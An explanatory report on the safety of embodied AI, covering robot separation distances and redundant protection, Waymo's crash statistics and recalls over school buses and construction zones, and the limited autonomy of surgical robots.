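In the table's example, a person walks at 1.6 m/s toward a robot moving at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
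|---|---|---|
| Sₕ | How far the person moves before the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| Sᵣ | How far the robot moves before it starts braking | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| Sₛ | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensor detects it | |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | |
| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's position | C, Z_d and Z_r together: 0.20 m |
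| Sₚ | Protective separation distance | 1.09 m |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's own movement. Each additional tenth of a second before the robot begins to brake adds 26 centimeters. If a learned person detector needed half a second instead of a tenth, the distance would nearly double to 2.13 meters, even if the detector never made a mistake. Uncertainty about the robot's position is rarely a problem, since it is typically about 0.1 millimeters, according to *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot*.

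The calculation assumes a walking person. ISO 13855, the general machinery standard for such distances, sets the approach speed at 2 m/s in some cases, according to the trade publication Motion and Mechatronics. At that speed, the required distance in the example would be 1.25 meters. Someone who runs or trips toward the arm could still reach it before it stops.

Some robots may touch people while moving if the force and pressure of contact stay below what a person can tolerate. These power and force limits vary by body part, because a forearm can tolerate more than a face. In a simple model that treats the body as a spring, the peak force is v√(mk), where v is the speed of contact, m the effective mass and k the stiffness of the body part. With an effective mass of 10 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per meter, contact at 1 m/s produces 500 newtons, about the weight of a 50-kilogram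 person, and contact at 0.25 m/s produces 125 newtons.

Force limits favor light arms and slow movements. They also depend on what the arm is holding, since a gentle push with a knife is still dangerous. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that operators typically set one constant speed that would be safe in the worst collision possible at the workplace, so the robot works slowly even when nobody is near.

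### What the protection costs

Suppose the arm in the worked example can reach 0.85 meters in every direction and people can approach from all sides. The arm sweeps a circle of 2.3 square meters. A fixed zone that extends the 1.09-meter separation distance beyond that circle covers 11.8 square meters, about five times as much. Halving the arm's speed while braking equally hard would cut the separation distance to 0.69 meters and the zone to 7.4 square meters, but each movement would take about twice as long.

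A large zone also causes more stops. If 30 people an hour cut across the edge of the zone and each stop takes ten seconds, the robot loses about 8% of its working time to people who never meant to approach it. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) points out that such stops also make output harder to plan, because they depend on where people happen to walk.

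In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in two working factories. They recorded where people walked over several shifts, then calculated how often zones of different sizes would have stopped the robot and how fast it could safely move in each. In one cell they proposed cutting the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 meters. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. The result is encouraging but hard to check, because confidentiality agreements kept the researchers from publishing the full data.

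The two companies allowed the trial partly because the camera only advised a safety engineer and could not change the robot's protection by itself. They were still reluctant to alter a safety setup that had already passed its acceptance test, since any change requires a new risk assessment. The researchers could not recruit a third company. They cite a survey of German firms that install robots, in which 75% said safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to use data to reassess a robot already in operation.

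Better software could recover more of the lost output. Bajrami and colleagues cite a laboratory system that continually adjusts the zone to the arm's movement, which cut task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed zone. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that uses a person's acceleration to predict how close they will come. Standard systems assume that people walk at a constant speed, which causes needless halts. These methods need more detailed information about people than a simple scanner provides, and engineers must increase the safety distances if the sensors are less accurate, according to *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025).

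### Redundancy and common causes

A second scanner can back up one that fails. Suppose each of two complete protective channels, from sensor to motor switch, fails once in 10,000 demands. If they fail independently, they fail together once in 100 million demands (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴).

Redundant channels are never quite independent, because a power surge, wiring mistake or software bug can make them fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. Engineers use a factor β for the share of a channel's failures that have a common cause. If each channel fails with probability p, two channels fail together with a probability of about βp + [(1 − β)p]². With p at 10⁻⁴ and β at 5%, shared causes alone contribute 0.05 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 200,000 demands. That is 500 times the rate for two fully independent channels.

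| Share of failures with a common cause | Two channels fail together | Three channels fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 trillion |
| 1% | about 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 5% | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

Adding a third channel barely helps once most of the pair's failures come from common causes. Engineers gain more by making the two channels different from each other, for example by pairing a camera with a laser scanner or using processors from separate manufacturers. Reducing β, the fraction of a channel's failures that it shares with the other, from 5% to 1% makes the pair fail about five times less often. Two neural networks trained on the same images could easily share half of their failures, in which case adding the second would only halve the failure rate.

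In Simplex, too, if the monitor uses the policy's camera, glare can both cause a dangerous command and hide the danger from the monitor. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, ran the neural network and the safety software in two isolated parts of one computer, so that a crash or cyberattack in the network's part could not reach the other. The safety software also takes over if the network responds too late, which can happen on general-purpose AI hardware. Their design worked on a balancing pendulum and a small rover. But both parts ran on one chip, so a failure of the chip or its power supply could disable both.

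An isolated safety monitor will stop the robot more often because it knows little about the robot's task. Amit Goel of the chipmaker Nvidia takes nearly the opposite view to Nesti and colleagues. He told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Mint, that a humanoid's "safety brain" and "functional brain" need to communicate often and in detail. That could prevent many needless stops, but each connection is another way for an error in the learned part to mislead the safety system.

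### When stopping is dangerous

The methods described so far work best for a machine that is safe when it stands still. A robot arm bolted to the floor usually is, so its protection system can simply cut the power and apply the brakes. Other machines have to keep working after a fault, at least until they reach a safe state, which requires much more of the backup system.

A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air. Hobbs and colleagues describe backup controllers that fly it in a safe circle, but the aircraft must eventually land. A car that stops in a live lane may be hit from behind. To pull over, it needs a place to stop, and working steering, brakes and sensors for perhaps half a minute after the fault. Even a careful stop can create a hazard when many cars make it at once, as Waymo's did during a power cut in San Francisco. A surgical robot that freezes with an instrument inside a patient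 could tear tissue when the patient breathes, but withdrawing the instrument automatically could be just as harmful.

A two-legged robot falls over if an emergency stop cuts its power. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds, according to the article in Mint. If a rigid robot 1.7 meters tall tips over, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s, or 16 miles an hour. People also have to be kept farther away, because the robot can land anywhere within its own height. If the fall takes one second, replacing the arm's stopping time and distance with those of the falling robot raises the separation distance in the worked example from 1.09 meters to about 3.8 meters. A factory that has to keep people that far away gains little from a robot shaped to work where people do.

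An expert panel at the International Organization for Standardization is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance, and expects to publish it by mid-2028. Until then, makers have little agreed guidance on what a humanoid should do when it loses its balance near someone. Makers told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of no one a humanoid had seriously injured or killed. That is weak evidence that humanoids are safe near people, because many of them work apart from people. Agility's robots at a car-parts factory, for example, work inside a Plexiglas cage.

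Some humanoid robots may leave their safety cages before the standard is ready. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects this within 18 months, or by about April 2028. This is one technology writer's forecast, but he reports that Agility, Boston Dynamics and 1X already have large advance orders for robots that work alongside people.

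The German company Neura says that if a knee joint, for example, stops responding, its 176-pound humanoid first tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself instead of toppling outward. That would greatly reduce the area at risk. But the robot would have to collapse this way with a failed joint, and if the collapse needs working motors, it would not help after a complete loss of power. Sárosi found that researchers are actively studying control methods for handling falls and hardware faults.

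Dexmate, an American company, puts its robot on wheels, with the battery and electronics in the base, so that it stays upright when it loses power. Engineers can then use an ordinary protective stop. The robot can't climb stairs or cross rough ground, but these abilities matter little in most factories and warehouses, so legs seem to add a safety problem there without adding much useful capability.

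### People as the backup

When engineers cannot build an automatic backup, they often ask a person to watch the machine and take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why this tends to work badly. Designers automate what they can and leave people with whatever is too difficult to automate. Even motivated people can watch effectively for a rare event for only about half an hour. They also lose their skills through lack of practice, so they may be unprepared to take over when they are most needed. By this reasoning, making a machine more reliable can make the person a less reliable backup, because they get less practice at taking over.

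A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 fits her description. A test car running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

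The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. But Uber had programmed it to wait a second before acting in such cases, because false alarms might otherwise make it brake hard. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its software was driving, which removed an independent safeguard. That left the operator in the driver's seat as the backup, and she had been looking at her phone until about a second before the crash.

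The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including its weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. A second operator might have noticed the first looking at a phone, but would not have been a fully independent channel, since both could have become bored on the same quiet road.

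Remote staff have even less time to prevent a crash. At 45 miles an hour, a car travels 20 meters every second. If a remote operator needs five seconds to receive the video, understand the scene and respond, the car will have traveled 100 meters. Remote help is therefore much better suited to machines that have already stopped safely and need advice, such as how to get around a blocked lane. The machine also needs its own safe response for when the connection fails.

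A small remote team can serve a large fleet only if the machines need help at different times. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs two minutes of help once every five hours. That would keep about seven people busy, so a team of ten would usually cope. If a storm or a power cut leaves every car needing help at once, the same ten people would take three hours and 20 minutes to help them all. A company can hire more staff or improve its cars so they handle more situations alone, but it has to plan for the worst hour, because that is when stopped cars are most likely to block an ambulance or fire engine.

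## What does the record of driverless cars show?

Driverless taxis have the longest public safety record of any embodied AI that works among people without supervision. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver or safety operator inside. They injured people far less often than human drivers do on the same city streets. But they repeated some mistakes, such as driving past stopped school buses, sometimes after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

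### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo publishes its crash rates for Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, alongside an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance. It counts every crash of a given severity, regardless of who was at fault. The crash counts in the table are calculated from its published rates and differences.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
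|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 | about 58 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 | about 437 | 82% fewer |

With only three crashes, chance could have affected the count. Its 95% range is 0.6 to 8.8, but even 8.8 would be 85% below what human drivers would have caused. The count could still rise, because Waymo classifies serious injuries from police reports and leaves a case as "unknown" until it gets the report.

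Waymo's cars do best at intersections, where they had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. They do worst in rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them the Waymo was probably the vehicle in front, which can do less to prevent the crash than the one behind.

### How Waymo estimates the human rate

The estimate starts with police crash records and traffic volumes from the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo then has to make the human figures comparable with its own.

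The human benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles. Waymo's mileage usually includes only one of the vehicles in a collision, so the matching human figure is crashed vehicles per mile. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so using crashes per mile would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

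People also fail to report many crashes to the police, whereas federal rules require Waymo to report even minor ones. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious-injury crashes or airbag deployments, so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

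Location matters more. The injury rate for human drivers is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, and it varies within each city too. Waymo therefore weights each area's human crash rate by how much its cars drive there. Driving is also more dangerous late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the comparison doesn't measure safety on winter roads.

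Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, since police records also omit untouched vehicles. If a Waymo stopped suddenly and two cars behind it collided with each other, the crash would not be counted. Crashes that human drivers cause in this way are left out too, but the omission would matter if driverless cars cause them more often than human drivers do.

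The human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, tired or texting. Waymo argues that this is the right group for measuring how its service changes road safety, because those people are on the road today. But the group doesn't suit Britain's test of a "careful and competent" driver. Even if careful drivers had only a third of the average rate of serious-injury crashes, they would have had about 19 over Waymo's mileage, compared with Waymo's three.

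Newer cars explain little of the difference. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared injury claims over 25 million driverless miles and found 92% fewer than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models. Empty cars might explain a little more, because a Waymo between passengers has nobody inside to hurt. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag deployments is the same 82%.

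### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

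Its researchers addressed the reporting problem by filtering the companies' crashes instead of raising the human crash rate. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes on public roads and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them, including 64 involving driverless Waymos.

| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
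| Crashes compared | Those with injuries or airbags | Those people would normally report to police |
| How it handles unreported crashes | Raises the human injury rate | Removes minor driverless crashes |
| All police-reportable crashes | Not the main measure | 68% fewer |
| Injury crashes | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |

The two analyses nearly agree on injuries. The 68% figure is lower mainly because it includes less serious crashes, for which Waymo's advantage seems smaller. IIHS's method may also understate Waymo's advantage somewhat, because it counts every driverless crash that a reasonable person would report. Human drivers often leave such crashes unreported to protect their insurance premiums, and about half of all human crashes never reach the police.

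The results for individual cities vary more. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the summary, used regional mileage from the Federal Highway Administration. Waymo began in San Francisco's dense center, where everyone crashes more often, so a regional average would make its cars look worse than a street-by-street comparison would. Including freeways in the human mileage would have the same effect, because people crash less often per mile on them.

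In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 4% more crashes than human drivers. Waymo had only begun limited service there in 2024, so the result depends on very few crashes. Human drivers in the study had about four reportable crashes per million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average two crashes in half a million miles, and one more would move the comparison by 50 percentage points. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers.

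Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often. This fits the pattern in Waymo's later data.

IIHS is independent of Waymo, but both analyses depend on Waymo for the number of miles and the descriptions of its crashes. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that the analysis is sound but weaker evidence that the underlying reports are complete, though companies risk federal penalties if they hide a crash. IIHS warns that reading crash descriptions one by one will not work for much larger fleets.

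### What the mileage establishes about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. Even if no crash involving its cars had been fatal, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on its death rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the US average for 2025.

But people have died in such crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing one person. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo and died after another car struck him. With two fatal crashes, the upper limit rises to 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the national average. An analyst who excluded both because other drivers caused them would also have to exclude from the national average the deaths that human drivers did not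 cause.

The national average is a rough benchmark for city driving because it includes rural roads and freeways. It also counts people killed, whereas Waymo's method counts vehicles in crashes.

Waymo's low number of serious-injury crashes is encouraging but doesn't establish that its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. The three crashes in that category include any fatal ones, so Waymo has had at most three fatal crashes among the cases it has classified. If one in ten of the 58 serious crashes expected from human drivers would have been fatal, that would be about six fatal crashes. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would then have three or fewer about one time in six by chance.

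Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would prevent many deaths, if they behave on the road as they did in simulation and don't cause new kinds of fatal crash.

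Waymo may soon have driven enough miles on real roads to show whether its rate of fatal crashes matches the national average. It passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and drove about 170 million more in the following year. With two fatal crashes so far, it would need to reach about 570 million miles in total without a third to show that it does. At last year's pace, that would take less than two more years. The result would describe a mixture of software versions, though, some of which have introduced new errors.

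### School buses

All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta reached such a bus from a side street and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus and drove down its whole left side, passing near students who were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA, the federal safety agency, opened an investigation on 17 October. Since Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

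Waymo found the cause that month. Its cars have long been designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict other road users' behavior. That version sometimes classified a car waiting behind or beside a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the path. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's explanation, lists 12 related traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November.

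The car had detected the bus. Its software had two sensible rules, to wait for a school bus and to keep out of its way, and when they conflicted it prioritized the wrong one. This systematic failure was present in every car with the August release, and miles driven before that release could not have revealed it.

Waymo updated the software in all its cars to fix the problem between 5 and 17 November, and in December it recalled 3,067 vehicles. In the United States, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, even if the company has already fixed the defect with a software update.

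The school district in Austin had recorded 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, including one just after a student had crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. Five came after Waymo told the district that it had updated the software, according to The Robot Report. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, which went out gradually. But *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the district told CBS News Waymo had received its 20th citation by 1 December.

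The August release does not appear to have been the only cause, so correcting that fault might leave others in place. Waymo linked 12 citations to the release, fewer than the company had received in Austin alone. Atlanta's school district counted six incidents, the first in May, months before the release, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

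The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while students were getting on and off buses. In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Tanya Topka of NHTSA then asked the company whether it would comply. According to the district, Waymo refused. The company pointed to its overall record, including 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers have. School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

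On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*, 2026) to find out whether the fix had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the fix.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is meaningful evidence of improvement, because the August fault alone led to about one and a half a week in the autumn of 2025. At that rate, Waymo would have received roughly two dozen more in the school weeks since March. However, a citation requires someone to record the incident and the police to act on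 it, so incidents may have continued without citations. NHTSA's query should help show whether they did.

### Why the average hides such errors

Nobody was hurt in any of the reported school-bus incidents, so they do not appear in Waymo's injury rates. Even if a Waymo had killed a child getting off a bus, the company's count of serious crashes would have risen only from three to four, and its record on them would still have been 93% better than that of human drivers.

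Counting errors per mile also makes them look rare, because most miles include no stopped school bus. Twelve citations in seven weeks, at two million miles a week, is about one for every 1.2 million miles. An American who drives 13,000 miles a year would take about 90 years to cover that distance. Parents would want to know how often the cars fail to wait when they meet a stopped school bus, and that rate must be far higher.

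Human drivers also pass stopped buses, and Waymo considered how often they do so before deciding on the recall. Ticketing one driver doesn't change how others drive, but a correct software fix can stop the whole fleet from repeating an error. A bad release can also spread an error to thousands of cars in a few weeks.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025, first in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master," as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. The safety record above is of little use for judging freeway safety, because the comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets.

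In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learn of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars failing to recognize the construction zone or giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second fault resembles the school-bus fault, since the software again ranked competing aims in the wrong order.

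Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. It updated the software to recognize construction zones better, give them more weight and slow down when the car might be in one. It also made its remote staff better able to help. Freeway rides resumed on 25 June.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo robotaxis drove into a closed construction area on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety." The DMV noted that the incidents came after the corrections that followed earlier incidents in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

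Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere but kept testing on freeways with a person at the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 19 November it filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, but had not yet finished a remedy (The Straits Times, 2026, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

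The company stresses that none of these recent events caused a collision or injury, but there were too few events for this to be strong reassurance. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car site's account of the filing, counts 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November. By the same reasoning that sets the limits on rare failures, 11 incidents without a collision are still consistent with a collision rate of nearly one in four incidents. Construction workers on foot would be among those at risk.

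Philip Koopman, a driverless car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the ban as a firmer response than regulators had given before. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco says the cars are still safer than human drivers, but told a television station that they often "can't understand context." Both comments appear in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). The two views are compatible, because a car that beats people at ordinary driving can still be worse than they are at working out why a row of cones is there.

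Two other recalls in 2026 involved unusual situations. Waymo paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, and recalled 3,791 vehicles. In November it filed a recall over intersections where police direct traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies, a crash prompted this recall. A Waymo stopped when an officer signaled, but when passing traffic hid the officer, the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. Uber's test car had a related weakness in 2018, when it discarded its earlier observations of Elaine Herzberg's movement.

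### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

Waymo says that the car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit the child. If so, it lost at least seven eighths of its kinetic energy, and a human driver might well have hit the child harder. NHTSA is asking whether the car should have been going more slowly before it braked, given the children, crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby.

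Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so driving slightly slower would have mattered. If the car had approached at 15 miles an hour and braked equally hard over the same distance, it would have stopped before reaching the child. Fast reactions can reduce the harm from a surprise, but they do not replace recognizing when one is likely. A careful driver who knows that children dart out near schools might have chosen the lower speed.

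### The San Francisco power cut

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and traffic signals went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they request confirmation from remote staff before going. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road, some of them blocking intersections. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

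Waymo said afterward that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Most of the cars' individual decisions therefore went well, and the failure was in the remote backup that the whole fleet shared. CBS News reports that Waymo's cars disrupted traffic again during the city's Fourth of July fireworks.

### Tesla, trucks and China

IIHS found police-reportable crashes involving Waymo, Cruise and Zoox, but could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because the other companies do not disclose their driverless mileage. American law requires them to report crashes but not miles driven.

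The gap matters most for Tesla, which opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the written descriptions of its early robotaxi crashes confidential, and IIHS's method depends on such descriptions to separate serious crashes from minor ones.

Tesla could show fairly quickly whether its cars match human drivers on safety if it published separate figures for miles with nobody supervising. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the parts of Austin it serves have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. About 920,000 unsupervised miles on similar streets without an injury crash would be enough to show with 95% confidence that Tesla's cars match those drivers. Showing that they match Waymo's own Austin rate of 0.52 per million would take about 5.8 million miles without an injury crash.

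Tesla's much larger mileage with its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), does not show how safe the software would be on its own. A person has to watch the road and take over when the software errs, so the crash rate reflects the performance of both. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the driver catches 99 out of 100. The car would have one uncaught mistake per million miles, but without the driver it would have 100.

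Driverless trucks have a much shorter record. The American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in May 2025 with nobody at the wheel, then put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer. By October it reported 100,000 driverless miles without a collision that it blamed on its system. Under the 3/n rule, this shows only that such collisions happen less often than about once every 33,000 miles. Trucks also drive mostly on freeways, where Waymo has had its worst difficulties.

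In China, Baidu runs a robotaxi service, Apollo Go, that is closer to Waymo's in size. Baidu said in November 2025 that its cars had driven over 140 million kilometers, or about 87 million miles, with nobody at the wheel. That is enough driving to compare injury rates with those of human drivers, but outside researchers would need crash reports like the ones NHTSA publishes to make the comparison. At least one Apollo Go accident resembles Waymo's freeway incidents. In August 2025, a car carrying a passenger drove into a deep construction pit in Chongqing. The passenger escaped without serious injury.

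## What holds back autonomous machines in hospitals?

Surgical robots are common in hospitals, but surgeons control nearly all of them. The best known, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, copies the hand movements of a surgeon at a console. Hospitals have over 10,000 da Vinci robots, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*. Robots that act on their own have reached patients mainly where the target, such as bone, stays still, or where a mistake usually causes only a delay, as in delivering linen. Learned policies have done well on soft tissue in animal organs outside the body. Those tests are far too small to show that the robots are as safe as a surgeon, and tests in living animals have barely begun.

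### Levels of surgical autonomy

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identifies 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023, and sorts them into five levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots cleared | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | da Vinci |
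| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action for one task | 4 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan for the patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 | TSolution One, which mills bone for hip and knee implants |
| 4, high autonomy | Does a whole procedure with little human intervention | 0 | |
| 5, full autonomy | Operates with no human involvement | 0 | |

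The other two robots at level 3 take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. At levels 2 and 3, the surgeon reviews the robot's proposed actions and decides which it should carry out. Bone suits this arrangement because it is rigid, so a plan based on a scan is still correct when the cutting starts. TSolution One, a successor to the 1990s ROBODOC, mills the bone on its own while the surgeon watches the tool and a monitor.

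Machine learning plays a small part in these machines. The FDA's documents mention it for only two of the 49 robots, for tasks such as steering the camera. Companies advertised learned features in three more whose FDA summaries did not mention any.

No comparable count seems to have replaced the one by Lee and colleagues, and *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review, still cites its finding that 86% of cleared robots are at level 1. Other researchers use different scales, so a level means little unless its scale is known. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* puts da Vinci at level 0. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4, although in the eye surgery the laser follows a programmed sequence once the surgeon has set it up. These different ratings don't make the machines any more independent than Lee and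 colleagues found.

### Stitching bowel

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), from a group led by Axel Krieger, sews soft tissue. In 2022 it rejoined cut bowel in four live pigs through small incisions. After a person approved its plan, the robot placed the stitches. They were more consistent in spacing and depth than those of expert surgeons, according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*.

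*Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that the surgical robot STAR placed only about 66% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt. At that rate, a robot would place all the stitches in a 20-stitch join correctly the first time in about one operation in 3,700. The operation is feasible only because a misplaced needle can usually be removed and reinserted.

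According to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*, STAR also needed specially marked tissue, a highly controlled setting and a fixed surgical plan.

### Removing gallbladders

Krieger's group then tried a learned policy that needs no marks on the tissue. In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a da Vinci robot performed part of a gallbladder removal on pig organs outside the body. The robot had to grip the neck of the gallbladder, put three clips on the duct that drains it, cut the duct, and do the same to the artery that supplies it. The task has 17 steps, including a return to the starting position after each clip or cut.

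The policy consists of two neural networks. Every three seconds, the first network, a planner, uses recent camera images to choose an instruction in ordinary words, such as to place the second clip on the left tube. If it predicts that a correction is needed, it issues one instead, such as to move the right arm to the right. The other network turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement.

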